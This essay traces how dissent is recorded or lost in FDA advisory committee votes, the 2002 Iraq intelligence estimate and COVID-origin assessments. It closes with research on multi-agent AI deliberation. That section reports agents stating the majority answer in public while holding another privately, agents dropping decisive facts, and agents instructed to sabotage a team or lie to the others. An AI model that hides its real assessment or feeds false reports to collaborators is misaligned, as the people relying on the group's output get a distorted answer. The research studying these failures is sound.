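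Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departed from its committees' votes more often when the committees were less united. Joseph Ross told MedCity News that this was the only major predictor of such disagreement. In Chan and Markou's data, the FDA followed 81.8% of majority recommendations and 97.4% of unanimous ones. The agency never approved volanesorsen, which a committee backed 12 to 8 in 2018. In 2019 it approved the cancer drug selinexor, although a committee had voted 8 to 5 to wait for more trial results.

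This pattern would appear if the FDA treated a narrow vote as a warning, but also if it ignored the split, because evidence that divides a committee is likely to divide the agency's own reviewers. The overall match rates also have more than one possible explanation. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may be persuaded by its advisers, the advisers may just predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or the agency may set up the committee to favour the decision it wants.

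Safety votes are an exception to the high match rates. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, reports that 13 of the 27 safety votes in the Zhang study ended in a mismatch. In 12 of the 13, the FDA was more lenient than the committee, meaning it had not taken the recommended step, such as adding a warning, within a year.

### Molnupiravir: 13 to 10

On November 30, 2021, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the benefits of molnupiravir, Merck's antiviral pill for COVID-19, outweighed its risks for adults with mild or moderate illness who were at high risk of becoming severely ill. Early trial results had suggested that the pill cut hospital admissions and deaths by about half. In the full results, 6.8% of patients on the drug were admitted or died, compared with 9.7% on placebo, a reduction of about 30%. The committee voted yes by 13 to 10, so two switched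 votes would have reversed the result.

The two sides agreed more than the vote count shows. Members on both sides worried about harm to a developing fetus and thought the benefit modest. Many who voted for the drug wanted to keep it away from pregnant patients, and some wanted the FDA to reconsider if a better treatment became available. Those who voted against it doubted that such a small benefit justified the risks. Some also feared that the drug, which works by introducing errors into the virus's genetic code, could help create a dangerous new variant.

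The FDA authorised the pill on December 23, with limits that match many of these concerns:

| Concern at the meeting | What the FDA did |
|---|---|
| Harm to a fetus | Advised against use in pregnancy, and recommended contraception during treatment and for a time afterwards |
| Modest benefit, with better drugs on the way | Allowed the pill only when other authorised treatments were unavailable or unsuitable |
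| New variants of the virus | Limited treatment to five days, but did not otherwise restrict use on this ground |

The authorisation followed the majority's verdict, but many of its limits answered objections that the minority had also raised. The committee was not the only influence on those limits. The FDA's reviewers had already flagged the risk in pregnancy, and the agency had authorised a more effective pill, Paxlovid, the day before. Still, the members' reasons were far more useful for writing the limits than the 13–10 vote count. The match-rate studies can't detect this kind of influence, because they record only whether the FDA followed a yes vote.

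The worry about variants had some basis. In 2023 Theo Sanderson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that virus genomes collected since 2022 carried a pattern of mutations typical of the drug, including a few small clusters of viruses that had spread between people. They did not find that the drug had produced a dangerous variant.

### Aducanumab: a nearly unanimous no

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that in one trial, but not the other, patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo. In the briefing papers for the committee's November 2020 meeting, the FDA's clinical reviewers were favourable, but its statistical reviewer disagreed, arguing that the evidence was not good enough.

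The agency asked whether the successful trial provided strong evidence that the drug worked, "viewed independently and without regard for" the failed one. Several members objected to the wording, since the failed trial was the main reason for doubt. The committee voted one yes, eight no and two uncertain. No member voted that it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence, ten voted that it was not, and one was uncertain.

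In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway. It used accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market if it changes a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The marker was amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had never voted on whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, so the FDA could say that it had approved the drug on a different basis. That was accurate, but the case also shows that an agency that writes the committee's questions can leave out the most important one.

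Three members of the committee resigned within days. One called the approval "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember", according to Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*. Aaron Kesselheim, one of the three, later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues. Another, David Knopman, had not voted at the November meeting because he had worked on the trials.

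The FDA approved the drug despite the vote, but doctors, insurers and members of Congress could see from the record that the agency's own advisers had found the evidence weak. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Medicare had done its own review, so the committee's record was at most one influence. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would discontinue the drug, citing a change in priorities, not safety or effectiveness.

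### Whether to keep the vote

A yes-or-no vote counts a reluctant yes the same as an enthusiastic one. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined 990 votes that cancer-drug advisers explained between 2008 and 2022. One member described the choice as "51-49 in my head", but only 9.3% of the votes came with any sign of difficulty.

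How often members had trouble voting depended on the wording of the question. They had trouble with about 4% of votes on whether the FDA should approve a drug and about 9% of votes on whether a drug's benefits outweighed its risks, though the two questions sound almost the same. One member wanted a drug approved but could not say that its benefits outweighed its risks, and said, "I hate this process of voting on this question".

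Greenberg and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no votes are adequate in most cases. That is fair if adequate means that voters are comfortable with them. But committee members can easily answer a badly chosen question, as most of the aducanumab committee did, without addressing the question the agency ends up deciding.

One possible remedy is to have members vote on a scale, which would show how strongly each of them felt. In 1992 an expert committee reviewing the FDA's use of advisers considered a scale of one to nine, but found the idea "too novel and formalistic" and preferred to make members choose. A scale would help when a voter is split 51-49, but it would not have helped with aducanumab, where the problem was the wording of the question.

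Robert Califf, who led the FDA until January 2025, wanted advisory committees to move away from what he called "gladiator votes" and towards discussion. But Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that an important meeting on opioids showed the limits of doing without a vote. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other FDA officials argued for keeping votes because they make the committee's advice clearer. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* describes voting as a critical component of the committees' structure.

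Califf was right that most of the useful information is in the discussion, but without a vote, the agency could pick whichever remarks suited it from a 400-page transcript, and nobody could easily prove that it had gone against its advisers. A vote also makes members take a position after a day of raising concerns. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees* reports a sensible further proposal, that the FDA publicly explain any decision that departs from the committee's advice.

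### The committees in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has been consulting its committees less often for years. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They also cite a finding that the share of new drugs reviewed by a committee before approval fell from more than half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs. That year the agency also held several "expert panels" outside the committee system, on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. These panels took no votes, and critics complained that most speakers shared the views of the agency's leaders.

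Committees nevertheless continued to vote on individual products in 2026. In June, one unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had at first declined to review (Alvarado (2026), *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In late July, one committee rejected a cell therapy for a heart condition linked to Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler (2026), *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*), and the next day another supported a melanoma drug despite FDA scientists' concerns (Gardner (2026), *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). In September, a panel backed a blood test for many cancers but said it should not replace recommended screening (Kelly (2026), *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing*).

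The closest of these votes concerned peptides, short chains of amino acids that some clinics sell as treatments. According to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026), a committee voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, to let pharmacies prepare two of them more widely. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the evidence for their benefits and safety as thin and the vote as a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The close vote might mean that experts are almost evenly divided, but it might also depend on who chose the 15 voters.

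### Who chose the panel

Chaudhry and colleagues show how much the choice of members can matter even at ordinary meetings. Half of the voters in their sample were temporary members whom the FDA had added for a particular meeting. In 18 of the 88 meetings, the FDA's action matched the recommendation of only the temporary members or only the permanent ones. A committee drawn entirely from one group might therefore have given different advice in about a fifth of cases. The FDA may have chosen the temporary members because they knew more about the disease, not because of their opinions.

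The clearest recent example comes from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises a different agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on which vaccines Americans should receive. On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 of its members, saying that conflicts of interest had turned the committee into a rubber stamp. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had publicly criticised COVID-19 vaccines or the policies around them. One withdrew before the first meeting. On June 26 the remaining seven voted 5 to 1, with one abstention, to recommend only flu vaccines without thimerosal, a preservative that opponents of vaccination had long blamed for autism, although studies had found no link.

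A 5 to 1 vote is evidence about what experts think only if the people choosing the panel did not select for the answer. Suppose that 80% of the qualified experts on some question hold one view and 20% hold the other. A random panel of seven would include at least five from the smaller group only about once in 200 draws, but someone who knows the candidates' views could choose such a panel every time.

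Kennedy's complaint about the old committee rested on the same principle, because a unanimous vote also means little if everyone on the panel has the same financial interest. The old members had gone through a long nomination and vetting process and had to disclose their conflicts, which is a reason to trust their votes more, but the vote count doesn't show this. Similarly, if a developer tried ten AI models and kept the five that agreed most often, the panel's vote count wouldn't show it. Even a full FDA transcript, which names every voter, does not list the candidates the agency passed over.

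## Dissent in a footnote: the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq

FDA advisers vote in public, and anyone can look up who said what. American intelligence agencies also record their disagreements under their own names, but in classified documents, so most people see only a summary. In October 2002, three parts of the US government disputed important judgments in an estimate of Iraq's weapons. Within two weeks, Congress voted to authorise war. The dissenters turned out to be right, or much closer to the truth than their colleagues.

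### How agencies write an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence agencies' most authoritative written judgment on a question of national security. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the agencies produce one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which manages the estimates, sets out the questions and has someone write a draft. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to agree on the text. An expert who objects to a passage can try to persuade the others and, if that fails, write a dissenting footnote. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate.

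The 2002 estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates board in the 1950s and 1960s, explained that the agency heads could argue with the director but "could not outvote him". If they still disagreed with his findings, they could dissent. An agency's dissent therefore has no more legal force than a Supreme Court justice's, and even a majority of dissenting agencies could not have overruled Tenet.

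An estimate typically takes three to six months, but this one took less than three weeks because senators who were about to debate the war asked for it in September. The agencies' analysts had one all-day meeting to review the draft. The NIC also skipped the usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later described them as "an amen chorus", saying that nobody outside held different views. Several analysts complained to the committee about the rush, but the committee did not think more time would have corrected the fundamental errors.

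### The three dissents

The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) open with the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Most agencies believed that Iraq was already rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They based much of this view on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

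The last column of this table gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion and reported in 2004.

| Who dissented | Where the dissent stood | What it said | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) | Two paragraphs at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer in the opening paragraph | Iraq's activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Iraq ended the programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it |
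| Department of Energy | One sentence in brackets, directly after the majority's view | The tubes "probably are not part of the program" | Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for artillery rockets |
| Air Force intelligence | A short note among the judgments on drones and missiles | The new drone's small size "strongly suggests a primary role of reconnaissance", not delivery of biological agents | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |

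INR's dissent was the most useful of the three because it gave its reasons. INR cited the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq had tested them and how little effort Iraq had made to hide the purchases, and it relied on the Energy Department's technical experts. INR was not entirely right, since it still thought Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making "at least a limited effort" to acquire the means. But it refused to predict when Iraq might have a bomb, because it saw no coherent programme whose progress it could project.

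The phrase "most agencies" concealed how close the disagreement was. According to the Senate committee, the majority on the tubes included two agencies that specialise in collecting signals and images and do not analyse intelligence from all sources. The four that did were evenly divided:

| Agency | Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | Yes |
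| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Probably not | Yes |
| INR | Probably not | No compelling case |

Like a judge who concurs only in the result, the Energy Department accepted the majority's conclusion but rejected the best-known evidence for it. Someone told only that the agencies had split 3 to 1 on the nuclear programme would not have known this, and would probably have thought the case stronger than it was.

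The estimate showed only the Air Force dissenting on the drones, but analysts at other agencies agreed with it. INR's drone analyst told the committee that the bureau had probably not joined the footnote because the process moved so fast, and added, "And [the Air Force] had footnoted it. So it was out there." DIA analysts also agreed, but their agency did not join because the body of the estimate was more cautious than the key judgments and never claimed that the small drones were mainly for biological weapons. When another estimate covered the subject in November, DIA and the Army both joined the Air Force's dissent. The number of names on a dissent is therefore a minimum count of those who agree with it, much as a published court vote can understate how many judges had doubts.

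Individual analysts had no footnote in which to record their dissent. The estimate said that Iraq's attempt to buy software for mapping the United States "strongly suggests" an interest in using drones against American targets. On the day the agency heads met, a CIA analyst suggested deleting "strongly" because new information indicated that the purchase might have been a mistake. The message reached the officer in charge only after the meeting, and Tenet and his deputy decided to keep the approved wording.

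No agency dissented from the high-confidence judgment that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, one of the estimate's gravest claims. Investigators later found no stockpiles of either. A right to dissent doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. The agencies had worked from much of the same reporting and shared the same assumptions, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

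### A doubt sixty pages from the claim

Another INR objection was much harder to find. Page 24 of the estimate stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore and yellowcake", a refined form of uranium, and described a reported deal with Niger. On page 84, in an annex and under a heading about aluminium tubes, INR called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious".

President George W. Bush told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Saddam had recently sought uranium in Africa. In March the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that documents describing the Niger deal were forgeries. A senior official told reporters that July that Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read INR's warning: "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document."

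Putting INR's sentence on page 24 would have been an obvious improvement, but it would not have been the first warning the White House received. The CIA had warned the White House directly and had persuaded it to remove a similar claim from a speech Bush gave in October 2002.

### What the public and Congress read

On October 4, three days after the agencies finished the classified estimate, the government published the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), a 26-page paper with almost the same key judgments. The paper omitted INR's alternative view. It attributed the view that the tubes were for conventional weapons to "some" specialists, without naming the Energy Department and INR. It replaced the Air Force's objection with a statement that "most analysts" believed the drone was probably for biological weapons, and left out the reason to doubt it.

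The paper also presented many judgments as facts. The agencies had written "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents", but the public version began with "Iraq has". It also omitted the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. It added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", which made the biological threat sound more alarming.

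Officials gave the Senate committee two explanations. The officer who oversaw the paper said he had told its drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided which part of the government would be the author. NIC officials also said they did not reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents because Iraq might learn which cover story was believable. The second reason is serious, but it does not explain what happened to the dissent on the tubes. The public paper revealed the possible cover story by mentioning conventional weapons, but left out that the government's own nuclear experts believed it.

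The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. It also noted that the dissenters on the tubes and the drones were "widely regarded as the primary subject matter experts". *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) states that the unclassified paper was the only comprehensive assessment of Iraq's weapons that the public saw before the war. The White House released excerpts from the classified version, including the dissents, in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

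Members of Congress could read the full estimate in guarded rooms, without their staff. The Washington Post reported in 2004, citing aides responsible for the document, that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Those who stopped there would have missed the doubts about African uranium, but they could still have seen the other dissents, which were all in the key judgments.

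### Whether better placement would have changed anything

At least one senator used the dissents. Bob Graham, then chairman of the intelligence committee, later wrote that the estimate contained "vigorous dissents", especially from the State and Energy departments, and that the public version had left them out. Graham was one of four senators who had requested the estimate. He, Richard Durbin and Carl Levin voted against the war, while Dianne Feinstein voted for it. These votes are very weak evidence of the dissents' influence, since senators who ask for an intelligence estimate before a war may already be sceptical.

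The administration had largely made up its mind. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate, that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Work on the public paper had started in May, after a meeting at the White House. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the Senate committee concluded in 2008 that several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons had gone beyond the available intelligence. In an attached dissent, four Republican members called the inquiry a waste of time and accused Democrats of cherry-picking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.

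It is less clear whether the desire for war also affected the estimate. In 2004 the Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments on weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb agreed in 2005, although it thought analysts had worked in a climate that did not encourage scepticism. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons, and found that the president's daily briefings had been more alarmist than the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), however, had argued that the sudden shift from earlier assessments "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence.

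The Iraq case shows that a summary can remove a dissent before most readers have a chance to see it. We cannot infer from it that a more prominent dissent would have prevented the war or even changed many votes. The administration went ahead even though the opening paragraph of the key judgments directed readers to INR's objection. Measuring the effect of placement would require showing the dissent in different places to readers who had not already decided.

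### New standards for analysts

Congress created a Director of National Intelligence in 2004 to oversee the agencies, and required the director to make sure they considered alternative analyses. Thomas Fingar, who had been a senior official at INR during the dispute over Iraq, became chairman of the NIC the following year.

Under ICD 203, a 2007 directive on analytic standards, analysts had to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgments. A 2015 revision gave probability terms numerical ranges, as the IPCC does, and barred analysts from putting a probability term and a confidence level in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

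Estimates also began to show differences in confidence more clearly. The key judgments of a 2007 estimate on Iran stated with high confidence that the country had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003. They immediately added that the Energy Department and the NIC had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme.

### The split over the origin of COVID-19

The assessments of where COVID-19 came from go further, because they report the split among the agencies instead of a joint answer that some agencies could dissent from.

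| | Natural origin more likely | Laboratory origin more likely | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the NIC | One agency | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI and Energy Department | CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the NIC | FBI, Energy Department and CIA | One agency, if no other agency moved |

This is much better than "most agencies", but it is still easy to misread. The 2021 summary did not name the agencies on either side, so readers could not tell whether the one agency that favoured a laboratory origin had special expertise. That agency was the FBI, which had moderate confidence, while the five bodies on the other side had only low confidence. The 2023 report named the FBI and the Energy Department and noted that they had reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but the public version did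 not give those reasons.

The CIA's move in January 2025 shows how a count of agencies' positions can exaggerate a change. The agency went from undecided to favouring a laboratory origin, with low confidence, and news reports at the time said the shift was not due to new intelligence. According to a memo described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". The memo emphasised that both explanations remained plausible and mentioned plans for an independent panel to study the question. Two agencies, whose names are blacked out, had changed their confidence in some judgments because of new reporting, which may be the more important development.

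News coverage often simplified these positions further. When the Energy Department changed its view in 2023, The Wall Street Journal's headline gave the department's conclusion, but its low confidence appeared only in the article. The White House's web page *Lab Leak* (2025) presented a laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) did something similar in June 2026 with a press release titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, referring to Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute.

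DiResta (2026) pointed out in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove* that the files accompanying the press release did not support its headline. They included no intelligence assessment that research funded by Fauci had caused the pandemic. They showed analysts weighing competing technical claims and consulting experts on both sides. After a tense briefing in Congress, an official had noted that the agencies had consulted every expert whom lawmakers accused them of ignoring. The headline gave no hint that the agencies were divided, and nobody knows how many people who saw it also learned that they were.

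People who look for the agencies' reasons will find little. The January 2025 memo became public only because U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for the release of such records, sued for it. In a cover letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies and departments that had withheld parts of the memo or of an earlier one, including the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department. The dispute continued in November, when a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence challenged ODNI's position that it could not release more. Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that the officer said the reports remained readable even after the sensitive passages had been removed.

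## What happens to minority positions when AI agents deliberate

The dissents on Iraq's weapons existed on paper before officials cut them from the public summary. When AI agents deliberate, a minority position can disappear during the discussion itself. An agent may never mention a fact that only it has, or it may object at first and then vote with everyone else. A synthesizer that reads only the final answers will then find no disagreement to report, even when prompted to report it.

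### Facts that only one agent has

Psychologists have studied this problem in people since the 1980s with hidden-profile tasks. In such a task, the facts that everyone shares favour the wrong option, and the facts that single members hold favour the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose a place of refuge:

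| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it has shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
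| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails, and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the shared facts. But the four private facts together suggest that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is impassable, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. Each private fact settles little by itself, so each agent has to mention a detail without knowing that it matters.

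Li and colleagues built a set of 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench, and tested 15 models on it, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When the facts were split among agents, they gave the right answer 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, while GPT-5 Nano was no more accurate after discussion than before it. Human groups also had difficulty with three of the tasks, going from 12.5% correct before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

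Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports a similar test of its Claude models in groups of four, with 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better of two options in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected from random choice. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

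Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its skill working alone reliably predicted how well groups of that model performed. Anthropic found that performance rose with the model's intelligence. The two tests used different tasks and model families, so both findings may be right, but the Mythos 5 result is a good reason not to treat the 30% figure as a fixed limit.

The tasks are also deliberately unusual, because the shared facts always mislead. If every model on the city engineer's panel receives the same inspection file, there is no hidden profile. The danger arises when the models search for evidence separately and only one finds the flood report.

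Li and colleagues also found that the groups went wrong mainly because agents didn't share what they knew. When the researchers forced each agent to list all its information in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shows that the agents could reason well from the facts once they had them. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything, without forcing them to, was much less effective. Their accuracy reached 46.7% on a smaller set of three tasks.

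### Agreeing in public

An agent can also have the right answer and not give it. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* by asking each agent for two answers in every round, one for the group and one that nobody else would see. They tested nine models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

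They explain the results with a simple model of a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. It depends on three quantities:

- *c*, the withholding rate, is the chance that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway;
- *a* is the chance that an agent that has done so also adopts that answer in private;
- *γ* is the net rate at which agents who see open dissent move towards the right answer.

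Suppose that almost everyone starts out wrong. In each round, the small group of agents with the right answer gains members at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ*, because open dissent makes others reconsider, and loses them at a rate of *ca*, because some of those who keep quiet end up convinced. The minority grows only if the gains exceed the losses, which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

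If *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the critical rate is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement less often than that, the group can recover from a wrong majority. At higher rates, the right answer disappears unless enough agents held it at the start.

The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion helped, as the model predicts. The pattern held on the researchers' own hidden-profile task, on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a fourth set of questions. Agents withheld less after reading that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and more after reading that the team valued cohesion.

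Encouraging agents to speak up may not be enough, though. Models that reason before answering voiced disagreement more often than the others, but they also switched their private answers to the majority's more readily, which lowered their critical rate. They tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues against it. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to state their private answers, in groups built from four different models, only the GPT-4o mini groups gained much, because agents in the other groups were already stating theirs publicly.

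The private answers are what a model writes when told that nobody will see them, and they don't show what it believes. The discussions were also limited to three rounds, with one clue per agent in each round and no free argument. Even so, the experiment gives developers a practical check, because a gap between private and public answers means that the public vote overstates agreement.

### Facts that drop out as agents talk

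Facts that agents do mention may drop out as the discussion continues. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (June 2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tracked individual facts through discussions among agents running GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5. They used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 broke each story into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and the agents then talked for three rounds.

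After each round, another model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages. A critical fact counted as surviving if any agent still mentioned it. By the third round, between 21.7% and 72.4% of the critical facts had disappeared, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read one another's messages. GPT-4.1 lost the most. Some of this loss happens without discussion, because a model also leaves facts out when it keeps rewriting its own answer. But on the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts over three rounds of open discussion, compared with 19.2% when they worked alone.

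The agents' positions converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is highest when a group divides evenly between yes and no, and zero when everyone agrees. For GPT-4.1, entropy fell steadily each round. Across the three models, the final majority matched what the same model would have answered if asked directly in 59 to 76% of cases. With only two possible answers, a fair number of those matches would have occurred by chance.

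A shorter list of facts can still be adequate, so Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the issue. After three rounds, it judged that they would in 64.5% of the dilemmas and 58.4% of the news stories. This is one model's opinion of other models' work, but it fits the finding that specific details disappeared more often than general statements. For example, agents might reduce "the last inspection took place before the flood" to "some concerns about the inspection" and then drop it altogether.

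Agents may drift towards the same view even without reading one another's messages. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (November 2026) gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss contested topics for ten rounds. For comparison, the same agents also spent ten rounds rereading and rewriting only their own answers. Working alone, the agents lost an average of 44% of the spread in their opinions. The groups lost even more in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a position ended up on the same side, so the groups were not meeting in the middle. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may hold their positions better.

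### Averaging the expert with everyone else

A minority of one may be the member who knows the subject best. Pappu, El and colleagues tested such a case in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (February 2026), using a well-known exercise in which a team stranded on the moon ranks 15 items by their value for survival. One of the four agents had NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's ranking had 82% more error than this expert's own when the other agents knew which agent was the expert, and 79% more when they didn't, so identifying the expert made no real difference.

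The transcripts show why. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the expert's points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more often did worse on the moon exercise and on a hidden-profile task about a student election, while teams that deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams diluted the expert's view further. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

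Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different models, some including GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five standard tests. They report losses of 6.3 to 41.1%, but the choice of baseline matters a great deal here. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Majority vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | At least one member right |
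|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The 41.1% comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where teams scored 28.0% and at least one member was right on 47.5% of the questions. The team scored only one point below the best single model and twice as high as a plain majority vote. The last column is also a demanding standard, especially for multiple-choice questions, because it includes lucky guesses that nobody could have recognised as right. MATH-500 was the only test where the team scored well below its best member.

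The table therefore shows that someone on the team often had the right answer when the team gave the wrong one, not that discussion ruins good answers. On the hardest test, correct answers worth nearly 20 points came up in the discussion but don't reach a user who sees only the team's answer.

### When the lone dissenter is wrong or lying

The habit of compromise can also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible survival ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's results hardly suffered. Averaging weakens a bad ranking just as it weakens an expert's.

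This protection seems to depend on the form of the answer. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent a false version of a news story, and 58.9% of the groups' final outputs repeated some of the misinformation. A likely explanation is that a team ranking items can compromise between seventh and ninth place, but a team writing a text has to either include an invented fact or leave it out.

The number of agents on each side also matters when one agent reads the others' opinions and decides alone, as a synthesizer often does. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* tested older models, such as GPT-4o, by having a representative agent consult five others. Most models remained fairly accurate when one or two of the five argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. A single misleading agent was also more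 persuasive when its argument was longer. A synthesizer that behaved this way would give too little weight to two agents who made correct but short arguments.

Anthropic's researchers directly tested how well models resist lies. A listening agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

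Anthropic argues that making an agent better at this test can make it worse at the hidden-profile task. An agent that trusts others more will listen to a lone dissenter with a decisive fact, but it will also believe a lone liar. A more suspicious agent will reject the liar but is also more likely to ignore the dissenter. Human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for instance, discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but still protect a lone witness.

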